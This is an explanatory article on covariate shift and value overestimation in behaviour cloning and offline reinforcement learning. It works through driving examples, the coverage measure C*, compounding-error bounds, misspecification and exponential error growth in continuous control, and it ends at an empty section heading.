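# Covariate shift and value overestimation in behaviour cloning and offline reinforcement learning

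## Learning to act from recorded behaviour

Behaviour cloning and offline reinforcement learning train an agent, such as a car, a robot arm or a program that suggests treatments, from records of how somebody else acted. Behaviour cloning (BC) trains the agent to copy the recorded actions. Offline reinforcement learning (offline RL) trains it to estimate how much each action is worth in the long run and take the action with the highest estimate. Neither method lets the agent try anything out during training, which is useful where trials are expensive or dangerous. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of medicine, where nobody would let a partly trained program treat patients. But the lack of trials also causes problems, because the agent doesn't encounter the consequences of its own choices until training has ended.

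### A driving log

Driving is a convenient example because the logs are large and easy to picture. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models for the robotaxi company Waymo on 447 thousand hours of driving, cut into 59.8 million 30-second segments. They used only the miles that human safety drivers drove, not those the cars drove themselves. For each moment, the data include the shape of the road, the traffic lights, the positions, headings and speeds of nearby road users over the past five seconds, and what everyone did next. *A Low-Cost, Open Platform for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a much smaller log of about half an hour, recorded as 19,206 camera frames at ten frames a second from a miniature car that a person steered with a gamepad. Each frame is stored with the car's steering and speed.

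The *state*, s, is the situation at a given moment, and the *action*, a, is what the driver does in it. The standard model of such a task, the Markov decision process, also includes Pₕ(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s at step h leads to state s′. "Markov" refers to the assumption that, given the current state and action, earlier ones do not affect this probability. The *horizon*, H, is the number of steps in the task. At ten decisions a second, half a minute of driving has a horizon of 300.

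A *reward*, rₕ(s, a), is a number that scores a single step, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over all H steps. Driving logs do not include rewards, so an engineer has to choose a rule for computing them, such as credit for progress and a penalty for any contact, and can choose a poor one.

A *policy*, π, gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state. The policy that produced the log is the *behaviour policy*, here the habits of the safety drivers. When it is good enough to copy, researchers call it the *expert*. Running a policy produces a *state distribution*, dₕ(s), the probability of being in state s at step h. This distribution depends on the policy as well as the road. On the same streets and in the same traffic, a driver who tailgates spends more time a few metres behind the car ahead than a driver who does not.

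The *performance gap* of a learned policy is the expected return of some better policy minus its own. Researchers working on BC usually measure the gap to the expert, while those working on offline RL usually measure it to the optimal policy, π*, which has the highest expected return. The two gaps are equal only if the expert is optimal.

### What an action is worth

Each reward covers only one step, so an action with a high immediate reward can still lead to a bad state. Suppose the car in front brakes. Keeping speed earns a reward of 1 for progress, but half the time it leads to a crash, after which there are no more rewards. The other half of the time it leads back to safe driving, which is worth 8 over the remaining steps. Braking earns 0 now but always leads back to safe driving. Keeping speed is therefore worth 1 + ½ × 8 = 5 and braking is worth 0 + 8 = 8, so braking is better despite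 its lower immediate reward.

These totals are values of the *Q-function*. For a policy π, Qₕ(s, a) is the expected return from step h onwards if the agent takes action a in state s and follows π after that. The calculation used a shortcut: it did not add up rewards to the end of the drive, but took one reward and added the value of the state that came next. The *Bellman equation* states the shortcut in general. In the form that Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, use for a fixed horizon, it amounts to

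Qₕ(s, a) = rₕ(s, a) + E[ Qₕ₊₁(s′, a′) ],

where E is the average over the next state s′, drawn from Pₕ(· | s, a), and over the next action a′, which the policy picks in s′. In words: an action is worth its reward now plus what the next action is worth, on average. After the last step there is nothing left to earn, so Q is zero there, and anyone who knows P and r can fill in all the values by working backwards. For the optimal policy the average over a′ becomes a maximum, because that policy always picks the best action:

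Qₕ*(s, a) = rₕ(s, a) + E[ max over a′ of Qₕ₊₁*(s′, a′) ].

Many papers study tasks without a fixed end. They multiply a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, with γ a little below 1, and 1/(1 − γ) then takes the place of H.

### Two procedures

Behaviour cloning is supervised learning, the same kind of fitting that trains a program to label photographs. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes the procedure. The expert's drives are recorded and split into pairs, each consisting of a state and the action taken in it. Training then adjusts the parameters of a neural network, one small random batch of pairs at a time, so that its output for each state moves closer to the recorded action. With a finite set of actions, the loss for a pair is −log π(a | s), which is small when the network gives the recorded action a high probability. With continuous actions,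 such as a steering angle, the loss is usually the squared distance between the network's action and the driver's. The trained network is the policy. The Waymo models use the first kind of loss because they predict short movements from a fixed vocabulary, for eight road users at once.

Breaking the drives into state-action pairs discards the record of which state followed each action, so nothing in BC's training represents where an action leads. The loss is also averaged only over the states that the expert visited. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, concludes that a low imitation error does not guarantee success in deployment, which depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states the robot encounters.

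Offline RL keeps the whole transition: state, action, reward and next state. There are several families of methods, including some that first estimate P from the data and then plan with the estimate, but the ones that matter most here learn a Q-function. The simplest recipe in Levine and colleagues' tutorial is ordinary Q-learning with the exploration taken out. Start with any Q-function, typically a neural network with random parameters. For each transition in the log, compute a target,

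r + max over a′ of Q(s′, a′),

and adjust the network to reduce the squared difference between Q(s, a) and this target. Repeat until the estimates settle. The last stage, *policy extraction*, turns the Q-function into a policy, in the simplest case by taking the action with the highest Q in each state. Where there are too many actions to compare, as with steering angles, a second network learns to output actions that score well.

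The reward and next state in the target come from the log, but a′ is the action with the highest current estimated value in s′, possibly one that no driver ever took there. The target also contains an estimate, so the network trains partly towards its own earlier output, which is called *bootstrapping*.

| | Behaviour cloning | Offline RL with a Q-function |
|---|---|---|
| Data | states and actions | states, actions, rewards and next states |
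| Minimises | difference between the policy's action and the recorded one | difference between Q(s, a) and reward plus estimated value of the next state |
| Output | a policy | a Q-function, then a policy extracted from it |
| Needs a good demonstrator | yes | not necessarily |

The last row is the usual reason for accepting the added complexity of offline RL. *SynIL* (2026) points out that BC's loss weights every recorded action equally, so a lapse of attention counts as much as a skilful manoeuvre. With rewards, offline RL can distinguish the two and perhaps learn a better policy than the one that produced the log.

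### What the records leave out

Behaviour cloning and offline reinforcement learning both start from *observational* data. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) distinguish two regimes of learning, "see" and "do". In the "see" regime, the learner receives records of another agent following its own behaviour policy. In the "do" regime, the learner chooses the actions and observes their effects. Data from the "do" regime are *interactive*, and they are also *on-policy* if the policy being trained chooses the actions.

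Observational data can still support conclusions about cause and effect. If a log holds thousands of cases in which drivers braked in similar states, the average outcome is a fair estimate of what braking there would do for a new driver. This requires the state to include whatever the drivers were reacting to, and it often does not. Even when it does, the log supports such estimates only for actions the drivers took.

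*A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) puts this formally: the actions in the dataset come from the behaviour policy, and the states come from the distribution that this policy induces. The dataset therefore has gaps in both the actions and the states it covers.

A car's position depends on what its driver did a moment earlier. A careful driver rarely ends up half over the lane marking and pointing at the kerb, so the log has few or no examples of how to get out of that position. This leaves open how the agent should act in states the expert never reached.

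Even when the log contains a state, it may not show what each possible action would lead to. If every recorded driver braked when the car ahead braked, there is no record of whether swerving onto the hard shoulder would have been better or fatal. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says this makes offline learning harder than learning by interaction, because the learner does not know the consequences of the other actions and cannot try them.

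No method can answer either question from the log alone without assuming something about how unrecorded cases resemble recorded ones. In practice, a neural network supplies this assumption implicitly. It returns an output for any input, such as a steering angle for a position no driver was ever in or a Q-value for a swerve no driver ever made, and nothing in the output shows that it is a guess.

BC faces the first question. *Covariate shift* is the mismatch between the states in the training data and the states that the learned policy visits. It does damage because the policy's own mistakes can take it to states where it had no examples to copy. The second question hardly arises for BC, which doesn't use the value of actions nobody took. Offline RL faces it in every target and again at policy extraction. *Overestimation* is the systematic tendency for the estimated value of the chosen action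 to exceed its true value. Offline RL also faces the first question, since a policy that acts differently reaches different states. It can't avoid this by staying close to the recorded behaviour because, as Levine and colleagues observe, a policy has to act differently from that behaviour to do better.

### Coverage and C*

How serious the gaps are depends on the log. *Coverage* is how well the data include the states and actions that some target policy would use, and the usual measure takes the optimal policy as the target. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, built a theory of offline learning around this measure, written C*. For each pair of a state and an action, divide the frequency with which the optimal policy produces the pair by its frequency in the data. C* is the largest of these ratios:

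C* = max over (s, a) of d*(s, a) / dᵇ(s, a),

with d* for the optimal policy and dᵇ for the data. In a task with a fixed horizon the maximum runs over the steps as well, as in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

A driving task with two states and one decision shows how this works. Nine times in ten the road is clear and the right action is to keep speed. One time in ten the car in front brakes and the right action is to brake. Here are four possible logs, with the share of records in each that covers the two state-action pairs the optimal policy uses.

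| | Clear road, keep speed | Car brakes ahead, brake | C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | 0.90 | 0.10 | |
| Attentive drivers | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Distracted drivers, who brake one time in five | 0.90 | 0.02 | 5 |
| Test track, all four pairs equally often | 0.25 | 0.25 | 3.6 |
| Drivers who never brake | 0.90 | 0 | infinite |

For the distracted drivers the ratios are 0.90/0.90 = 1 and 0.10/0.02 = 5, so C* is the larger value, 5. A thousand of their records contain about 20 examples of correct braking, compared with 100 for the attentive drivers. The test-track data includes every action in every state, but its C* is higher than one might expect because most of its records show situations a good driver would seldom meet or actions a good driver would never take. C* cannot fall below 1, because both sets of frequencies add up to one, so the data cannot exceed the optimal policy's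 frequency on every pair that policy uses.

Each ratio is the product of two factors, which correspond to the two questions. The first, d*(s)/dᵇ(s), is how often the optimal policy is in the state divided by how often the recorded drivers are. The second is one divided by the probability that the recorded drivers take the optimal action in that state. For the distracted drivers, the 5 comes entirely from the second factor. In a longer task, the first can be just as large. If the optimal policy keeps a long gap 90% of the time and the recorded drivers do so 30% of the time, the first factor is 3 in that state, however well those drivers act there.

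The larger C* is, the more data a method needs. For problems with one state and one decision, Chen and colleagues show that a suitably cautious method gets within ε of the best action's value with a number of records proportional to C*/ε², ignoring logarithmic terms. If C* is five times larger, the method needs about five times as many records. When C* is infinite, more records from the same drivers don't help, because none will contain the missing action. The economics survey reports that in this case no algorithm can be guaranteed to do better than the behaviour policy. This is a worst-case result, and a particular log may still allow some improvement. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that their method, again with a single decision, can compete with any policy that the data cover, whether or not that policy is optimal.

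Nobody can compute C* for a real driving log, because that requires knowing the optimal policy. It is useful in theory, where it lets one result cover everything from expert demonstrations to haphazard exploration. Its limitation for BC is that it compares the data with the states that the *optimal* policy visits, while a learned policy visits others. The attentive drivers' log has a perfect C* of 1, but it contains no record of a driver having to recover after braking too late.

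## How a cloned policy's mistakes compound

A policy cloned from careful drivers will sometimes brake too late or steer a little wide, which puts it in states that its training data barely cover. Theorists first concluded that the resulting loss of reward can grow with the square of the horizon. More recently, they have concluded that the loss need not grow faster than the total reward available, provided that the policy could have copied the expert exactly.

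### The H²ε bound

Assume each step's reward lies between 0 and 1 and the expert is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in the same state. A mistake is any action that differs from the expert's. Let ε be the cloned policy's average mistake rate per step in the states the expert visits. Engineers can estimate ε by testing the policy on recorded drives held out of training. Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the policy's performance then falls short of the expert's by at most H²ε.

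To see why, first suppose the expert drives and we check at every step what the cloned policy would have done. Let εₕ be the probability that the cloned policy would err at step h. These probabilities average ε over the H steps, so they add up to Hε. The probability of at least one such error during the drive is at most Hε.

Now put the cloned policy in control, with the same traffic and the same luck. Up to its first mistake it takes the expert's actions, so it passes through the expert's states. The probability that it ever makes a mistake is therefore the same as before, at most Hε. A drive without a mistake loses nothing, and a drive with one loses at most 1 per step, or H in total. Hence

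performance gap ≤ Hε × H = H²ε.

One factor of H comes from the number of steps at which the policy can make its first mistake, and the other from the number of steps over which that mistake can keep adding to the loss. The proof must use the worst-case loss for every step after the first mistake, because ε measures the policy's error only on the expert's states.

Take a horizon of 100 and a mistake rate of 0.001. If each mistake cost one step's reward and had no other effect, the expected loss would be 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. Suppose instead that the policy never repairs its first mistake, and loses 1 at that step and at every later one. By step h it has gone wrong with probability 1 − 0.999ʰ, so the expected loss is

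(1 − 0.999¹) + (1 − 0.999²) + … + (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) ≈ 4.9,

about 49 times as much. The difference widens with the horizon:

| H | Each mistake costs one step | First mistake never repaired | Bound H²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

Doubling the horizon H from 100 to 200 steps nearly quadruples the loss. The growth has slowed by 1,000 steps, because 63% of drives have already gone wrong and no drive can lose more than H.

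The loss at H = 100 is about half the bound because the mistakes are spread evenly over the drive, so on average half the drive remains when the first one happens. If all the mistakes came at the first step, one drive in ten would go wrong immediately and lose all 100 steps, giving an expected loss of exactly 10, which equals the bound. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example of this form from the 2010 paper to show that nobody can improve the bound in general. They also cite a formula that Kääriäinen found in 2006 for predicting each item in a sequence from the one before. With the numbers used here, it gives about 4.7 expected errors, so the effect isn't limited to driving.

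Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, describes compounding errors in a racing game, where linear regression mapped screen images to a human player's steering. The error on held-out data was close to the training error, which rules out overfitting. The cloned policy still left the road three or four times a lap, and it kept failing several times a lap however much data the researchers added. Bagnell also cautions against taking H literally as the length of the task, because the relevant length is how long one mistake can continue to have effects, which may be much shorter.

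### Recoverability

How long a mistake matters depends partly on the task. A driver can correct a 20-centimetre drift but not a plunge off a cliff. *Recoverability*, u, is the largest loss of return that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. It is small if the expert can always recover within a few steps, and it can be as large as H if some mistakes are irreversible.

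Ross and colleagues use it for a second bound. Start with the expert driving all H steps. Then let the cloned policy take step 1 and the expert the rest, then steps 1 and 2, and so on until the cloned policy takes every step. Each change swaps a single action, with the expert in charge from then on. If that action is a mistake, the swap costs at most u, and otherwise it costs nothing. Adding up the H swaps gives

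performance gap ≤ u × H × ε′,

where ε′ is the mistake rate in the states that the *cloned policy* visits.

The bound uses ε′, the mistake rate in the policy's own states, instead of ε, the rate in the expert's states. In the earlier example with H = 100, suppose that an expert could repair any mistake with a loss of 1, so that u = 1. The cloned policy makes mistakes in only 0.1% of the expert's states, but after its first mistake it gets every action wrong. Covariate shift therefore raises its mistake rate to 4.9% in its own states, and the bound gives 1 × 100 × 0.049 = 4.9, the same loss as before.

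So an easily recoverable task does not protect a cloned policy that has never learned to recover. Recoverability does determine how much lowering ε′ can help. Interactive methods such as DAgger lower ε′ by asking the expert to label states that the learner itself reaches. If ε′ falls to 0.001, the bound is 0.1 when u = 1, but still 10 when u = 100.

### Counting whole drives

The H²ε bound takes ε as given, so it doesn't specify how many demonstrations a cloned policy needs. For about a decade, the usual answer combined the bound with a standard result from supervised learning. If BC chooses from a finite set Π of |Π| candidate policies that includes the expert, then with n recorded trajectories ε is about log|Π|/n. Let R be the range of the total reward, which equals H if every step can earn up to 1. The bound on the gap is then about RH·log|Π|/n, or H²·log|Π|/n when R = H.

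Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that one of these factors of H comes from the analysis and not from BC. For a deterministic expert inside the policy class, BC with the log loss has a gap of at most

8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. Apart from constants this is R·log|Π|/n. If the total reward is fixed, say 1 for reaching the destination and 0 otherwise, the horizon drops out altogether. If every step earns up to 1, the bound grows in proportion to H instead of H².

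A simpler version of the argument assumes only that the candidates are deterministic. Let q be the probability that a candidate disagrees with the expert *at least once* in a drive. This probability is the same whether the candidate or the expert is in control, because the two drives compared earlier are identical until the first disagreement. The gap is therefore at most R × q, and no correction for covariate shift is needed.

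We still need to show that q is small. A candidate agrees with the expert on all n recorded drives with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−qn). With |Π| candidates, the probability that any candidate with q above log(|Π|/δ)/n fits all the data is at most δ. BC picks a candidate that fits all the data, and at least one exists because the expert is among the candidates. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap of the policy BC picks is therefore at most R·log(|Π|/δ)/n.

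Suppose there are a million candidates and a thousand recorded drives, and δ is 1%. Then q is at most 1.84%, and with R = H = 100 the gap is at most 1.84. The older calculation multiplies this by another 100 and gives a bound of 184, which is useless because a drive is worth only 100.

The older calculation goes wrong by treating the share of drives with a mistake as the share of steps with a mistake, then multiplying by H to get back to drives. If a bad drive is wrong at every step, the two shares are equal and the multiplication is unnecessary. If a bad drive contains only one mistake, multiplying by H is correct, but the share of steps is H times smaller than the share of drives. Each half of the calculation is as tight as possible for some problem, but no single problem makes both halves tight.

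Neural networks output probabilities and rarely fit every action, so the analysis uses the log loss. Summing −log π(a | s) over a drive gives the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy would produce the whole drive, leaving out the transition probabilities, which are the same for every policy. Minimising the log loss therefore fits a distribution over whole trajectories from n independent samples. Standard theory then bounds the squared Hellinger distance between the learned distribution and the expert's by 2·log(|Π|/δ)/n. For a deterministic expert, q is at most four times this squared distance.

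A loss that just counts mistakes gives the same guarantee under ideal conditions, by the simplified argument. But if training stops short of the minimum by a small amount ε_opt, the gap can grow by RH·ε_opt, compared with about R·ε_opt for the log loss.

### Parameter sharing and interaction

The horizon can also affect the gap through |Π|, the number of candidate policies. A typical network uses the same parameters at every step, so a longer task does not enlarge the set of candidates. If each step has a separate policy, the number of combinations multiplies with every added step. For a task with 50 states and two actions, log|Π| is about 35 if one rule applies throughout and about 3,500 if each of 100 steps has its own rule. With separate rules, the gap again grows with H² when R = H.

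Foster and colleagues show that when each step has its own policy, a version of DAgger replaces R in the bound with u, which is much smaller if mistakes are easy to repair. That advantage disappears when steps share parameters. They construct a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every method, online or offline, has an expected gap of at least a constant times H/n, even though u = 1. So when the expert is in the policy class, online imitation cannot beat log-loss BC for every class, but it can for some. In one of their examples, which has only two steps, the expert's first action follows a very complicated pattern, but the second action can easily correct a wrong first one. An interactive learner can learn the correction instead of the complicated pattern, which an offline learner has to copy.

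### Experts who vary their actions

If an expert sometimes overtakes on the left and sometimes on the right, one disagreement no longer rules out a candidate. BC has to estimate how often the expert does each, and estimating frequencies is slow. The leading term of the bound becomes

√(σ² · log|Π| / n),

where σ² measures how much the expert's own random choices affect its return. To halve this term takes four times as many trajectories, whereas for a deterministic expert twice as many are enough.

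σ² can be as large as R², so when every step earns up to 1, the gap can reach about H·√(log|Π|/n). A fixed accuracy then takes a number of trajectories proportional to H². Foster and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this in general, even by querying the expert. The exception is an expert whose random choices have little effect on the return. If no single action can change the expected return by more than a constant in either direction, σ² and the number of trajectories are at most proportional to H.

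### What the experiments with Walker2d and Atari found

To test the theory, Foster and colleagues cloned experts in two standard benchmarks while varying the horizon from 50 to 500 steps. In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged figure must walk to the right. In the Atari game Beamrider, the policy takes the screen image as input and chooses among nine actions. The cloned network started from random parameters but had the same architecture as the expert's, so it could in principle represent the expert. They made the experts deterministic and scaled the rewards so that the expert's total reward was always about 1.

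The gap hardly changed with the horizon in Walker2d and shrank slightly in Beamrider. The researchers suggest that longer trajectories helped there because they contain more state-action pairs. Because the rewards are scaled, a constant gap means that BC loses the same share of the expert's return at every horizon, so the loss in unscaled rewards would still grow in proportion to H.

In two other tasks, the gap did grow with the horizon. When a small language model had to close a sequence of brackets correctly, the gap grew with the number of symbols left to write, and it grew slightly in a simple game of steering around obstacles. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the experts, which had to be more complex for longer tasks, and found that a rough measure of network complexity rose along with the gap. This is compatible with the theory, since log|Π| would rise too, but it means a longer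 horizon can make cloning harder even when the expert is in the policy class.

The theorem also does not fully apply to Walker2d, because its actions are continuous. Two continuous actions almost never match exactly, so counting disagreements is of little use. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) cites results that neither the log loss nor a count of mistakes can guarantee success with a deterministic expert in such tasks, where errors can grow exponentially. The flat curve for Walker2d is therefore better than the theory guarantees.

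### When no available policy matches the expert

Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, found nearly the opposite in similar tasks. They trained experts to control a simulated walker, dog and humanoid with access to the full physical state. They then cloned each expert into a policy that saw only the last three frames, and varied the horizon from 50 to 450 steps. Like Foster and colleagues, they scaled the total reward so that it did not grow with the horizon. They also divided the gap in reward between expert and policy by the policy's average error in predicting actions, so a higher ratio means that errors of the same size reduce reward more. The ratio rose steeply with the horizon for BC but less for DAgger, which they attributed to recoverability.

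Their explanation is *misspecification*, meaning that no policy available to the learner matches the expert. For example, an expert that sees the full state can react to things that a learner limited to three frames cannot see. Sampling error goes away as the number of demonstrations grows, but error from misspecification remains. Song and colleagues conclude that misspecification may be the more fundamental source of BC's dependence on the horizon.

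The comparison supports that conclusion but doesn't settle it, because the two experiments also used different tasks, inputs and losses. The loss probably doesn't explain the difference in results, since Foster and colleagues got similar results in Walker2d with squared error, the loss Song and colleagues used. But neither team varied the misspecification while holding everything else fixed.

Misspecification is common in practice. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that cannot recognise hand gestures at a junction as a human driver can. A humanoid robot cannot exactly reproduce human movements. Even a robot of the same model as the demonstrator may have slightly different limbs because of wear or manufacturing.

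Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that log-loss BC can learn a policy further from the expert than the best available one, even with unlimited data and perfect training. If the best available policy is at a squared Hellinger distance m from the expert, the learned policy can be at a distance of about H × m, where H is the horizon.

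Behaviour cloning (BC) can choose a policy that strays from the expert in more drives, because it minimises average log loss. Suppose each drive has 100 steps and one drive in a thousand is foggy. Policy A copies the expert perfectly except in fog, where it gives the expert's action a probability of only 1/10 at each step. Policy B gives the expert's action a probability of 0.998 at every step of every drive. A strays from the expert in about 0.1% of drives and B in about 18%. But A's log loss adds up over the steps of a foggy drive, so its average loss per drive is 0.001 × 100 × log 10 ≈ 0.23. B's is 100 × (−log 0.998) ≈ 0.20, so BC chooses B.

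Summing a loss over steps counts a hundred bad steps in one drive a hundred times, although the drive can only go wrong once. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that some dependence on the horizon H is unavoidable for any method that minimises a sum of per-step losses, including some interactive methods. Their construction uses a misspecification of only 2^−H, so the result has little bearing on how large the effect is in practice.

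The recorded data contain enough information to do better. The ρ-estimator compares candidate policies by the probability they give to whole trajectories, and limits how much any one trajectory can count. It finds a policy whose distance from the expert is within a constant factor of the best candidate's, whatever the horizon. But it is impractical for large networks because it has to compare each candidate with its strongest competitor.

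This result is compatible with the argument by Espinosa-Dice and colleagues that a learner bound to make some mistakes needs to interact with the environment to find out which are costly. The two claims concern different goals. The ρ-estimator finds a policy that behaves nearly as much like the expert as possible, without knowing the rewards. Of two policies equally close to the expert, one may fail in harmless situations and the other in fatal ones, and a learner can't tell which is which from demonstrations alone.

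### Which assumptions decide between the two pictures

The bounds are easiest to compare when the reward per step is at most 1, so that R = H. |Π₁| is the number of candidates for a single step, and ε_min is the lowest per-step mistake rate that any available policy can achieve in the expert's states.

| Assumptions | Bound on BC's gap to the expert, up to constants and logarithmic factors |
|---|---|
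| Deterministic expert in the class, one policy for all steps | H · log\|Π\| / n |
| Deterministic expert in the class, a separate policy for each step | H² · log\|Π₁\| / n |
| Random expert in the class, one policy for all steps | H · √(log\|Π\| / n), plus a smaller term |
| Deterministic expert outside the class, loss that counts mistakes | H² · (log\|Π\| / n + ε_min) |

With enough data, the first three bounds go to zero, but the last levels off at H²ε_min, which is the 2010 bound. Bagnell's racing game fits the last row better than the others because more data did not stop the crashes. Linear regression on screen images is unlikely to match a human player exactly, and Bagnell calls it "generally far too strict" to assume the target is in the class.

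How researchers measure misspecification also affects whether the horizon H appears in a bound. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) defines it as the probability that the best available policy deviates from the expert at *any* point in a trajectory. A policy with an independent mistake rate of 0.001 per step deviates in 9.5% of 100-step trajectories and 63% of 1,000-step ones, so a bound using this probability can leave out H and still get worse as H grows. Song and colleagues give a theoretical case in which even the best available policy moves away from the expert as the task gets longer. Observations are misleading with probability δ and the environment is random, so earlier frames do not help to correct the current one. The policy's distance from the expert grows in proportion to δH until it reaches its maximum.

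Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, ran a more controlled test of misspecification by varying the size of the learner's network in four control tasks. The expert's network had 64 units in each of its two layers, and the learners' had between 2 and 64. Both BC and DAgger did well at 64 units and got worse as the learner shrank. The expert and the number of demonstrations stayed the same, so this is good evidence that limited capacity hurts imitation. However, the researchers did not vary the horizon, so the results are not evidence that errors compound.

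DAgger's decline also shows that interaction does not fully solve the problem when the learner still has to copy actions it cannot represent. Viano and colleagues' own method also queries the expert in the learner's states, but it learns a Q-function, which can be much simpler than the expert's policy, and it still performed well with even the smallest networks. They prove that a learner that can represent only the expert's Q-function can succeed efficiently with such queries, while no offline method can in general. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026) finds a similar separation for language models, where offline imitation suffers when the expert's data has poor coverage and online imitation avoids this problem under certain structural conditions.

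Even when the policy class contains the expert, a cloned policy's mistakes can compound if the demonstrations contain errors that the learner is supposed to leave out. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) study an expert whose actions are randomly replaced with probability η, and ask how much data a learner needs to match the expert without the noise. With recorded trajectories alone, the amount grows exponentially with the horizon H, in proportion to (1 − η)^(−H). At a noise rate of 5% and a horizon of 100, only about one demonstration in 170 is free of replaced actions. If the learner can query the noisy expert in the states the learner itself reaches, the amount grows no faster than a power of H. Sriraman and colleagues propose that this explains cases that misspecification cannot, such as a language model that learns from a teacher with the same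 architecture. The result applies only when the learner aims to do better than the demonstrations. Foster and colleagues' bound still holds for a learner that only has to match the noisy expert.

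## Why errors can grow exponentially in continuous control

The bounds on behaviour cloning so far count mistakes, which works for a policy that presses one of nine buttons. But steering 2.01 degrees where the expert steered 2.00 also counts as a mistake, and a policy with continuous actions will make such mistakes at almost every step. The mistake rate ε is then about 1, so the bound H²ε is about H², which is useless because no policy can lose more than H.

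*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple example. A learner sees the exact value of an unknown function at n random points between 0 and 1, and knows that the function's slope never exceeds 1. The learner can estimate the function to within about 1/n, but the chance that the estimate is exactly right at a new point is zero.

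The obvious alternative is to measure the distance between the two actions. Suppose that changing an action by a small amount changes the learned policy's Q-value by at most L times that amount. Then

performance gap to the expert ≤ L × total distance between the two policies' actions in the expert's states.

This helps only if L is moderate, and L can grow exponentially with the horizon.

### How feedback amplifies a small deviation

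Suppose a car is x metres to one side of the lane's centre, and steering moves it by u metres per step:

new x = 0.9x + u.

With no steering, the offset x shrinks by 10% a step. The expert steers u = −0.4x, so the offset halves each step. But if every recorded drive stays exactly in the centre, the records contain only x = 0 and u = 0, and a policy u = kx fits them perfectly for any k. Suppose training produces k = 0.2. The policy then steers slightly away from the centre, and any offset is multiplied by 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 at each step. After 100 steps, an offset of 0.1 millimetres has grown to 0.1 × 1.1¹⁰⁰ millimetres, or about 1.4 metres. If it had grown by 0.1 millimetres a step instead, it would have reached about one centimetre.

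Both the car and the expert correct offsets in this example, so the growth comes entirely from the learner's own feedback. The loss in reward can't keep growing exponentially forever, because each step can lose at most 1. But until the car leaves the lane, the loss is an exponentially growing multiple of the original error.

### Two systems with identical demonstrations

A cautious learner could avoid this trap by choosing k = 0, but Simchowitz and colleagues construct a case in which no choice is safe, even though the system is *exponentially stable*, meaning that the effect of any disturbance fades at least as fast as ρᵗ, up to a constant factor, for some ρ below 1. This holds both when nobody acts (open-loop stability) and when the expert is in control (closed-loop stability). The expert is deterministic, and its actions change smoothly with the state. The learner does not know the dynamics.

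At the core of the construction are two systems, each with its own expert. The state is a pair of numbers, x and y, and the action adds u to one and v to the other. With the construction's free parameter set to 0.2, they are:

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| New x | 1.2x + 0.3y + u | −0.95x + 0.3y + u |
| New y | −0.3x + 0.6y + v | 0.6y + v |
| Expert's u | −1.2x − 0.3y | 0.95x − 0.3y |
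| Expert's v | 0.3x | 0 |

Each expert brings x to 0 in one step and lets y shrink by 40% per step. In demonstrations that start with x = 0, both experts choose u = −0.3y and v = 0, so the two systems produce identical records.

The learner can copy the response to y but has to guess the response to x, so its policy is u = ax − 0.3y, where a is the guess. Each step then multiplies x by 1.2 + a in system 1 and by a − 0.95 in system 2. To make x shrink, a must lie between −2.2 and −0.2 in system 1, and between −0.05 and 1.95 in system 2. These ranges do not overlap, so every choice of a makes x grow in at least one system. The best compromise, a = −0.125, still increases the size of x by 7.5% a step, which multiplies it by about 1,400 over 100 steps.

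Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but it would not imitate the expert's response to y. In system 1, x would grow by 20% a step if y did not pull it back, and the learner cancels this pull when it copies the expert's response, −0.3y.

Something also has to push x away from 0, so half the runs start in a separate region where the expert's first action follows a complicated curve. The learner can estimate this curve only to within an error εₙ, which shrinks as the number of demonstrations n grows. This error becomes the next value of x.

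Simchowitz and colleagues prove that some learner can reduce the training error to about εₙ in every such system. But for any learner that returns a smooth policy, there is a system in which the loss in execution is at least a constant times 1.05ᴴ × εₙ, up to a cap that depends on how smooth the policy is. If εₙ falls in proportion to 1/n, cancelling the factor 1.05ᴴ takes about 130 times as many demonstrations for a horizon of 100 and about 17,000 times as many for 200.

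The theorem also covers offline RL trained only on expert data, because its conditions apply to the policy, however that policy is found. Rewards do not help, since the cost function is the same in every system and equals zero along every expert run. Perfect coverage does not help either. C* is 1 because the expert is optimal here, but the learner fails in states that C* does not account for. Simchowitz and colleagues leave open how much data offline RL would need from worse demonstrators.

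They also ran several imitation methods on a system of this kind. As training went on, the error on held-out demonstrations fell, but the learned policies performed worse when executed, so choosing a network by held-out error alone would have picked the wrong one. Random actions did better than every learned policy because their effects fade in a stable system.

### Exceptions to the lower bound

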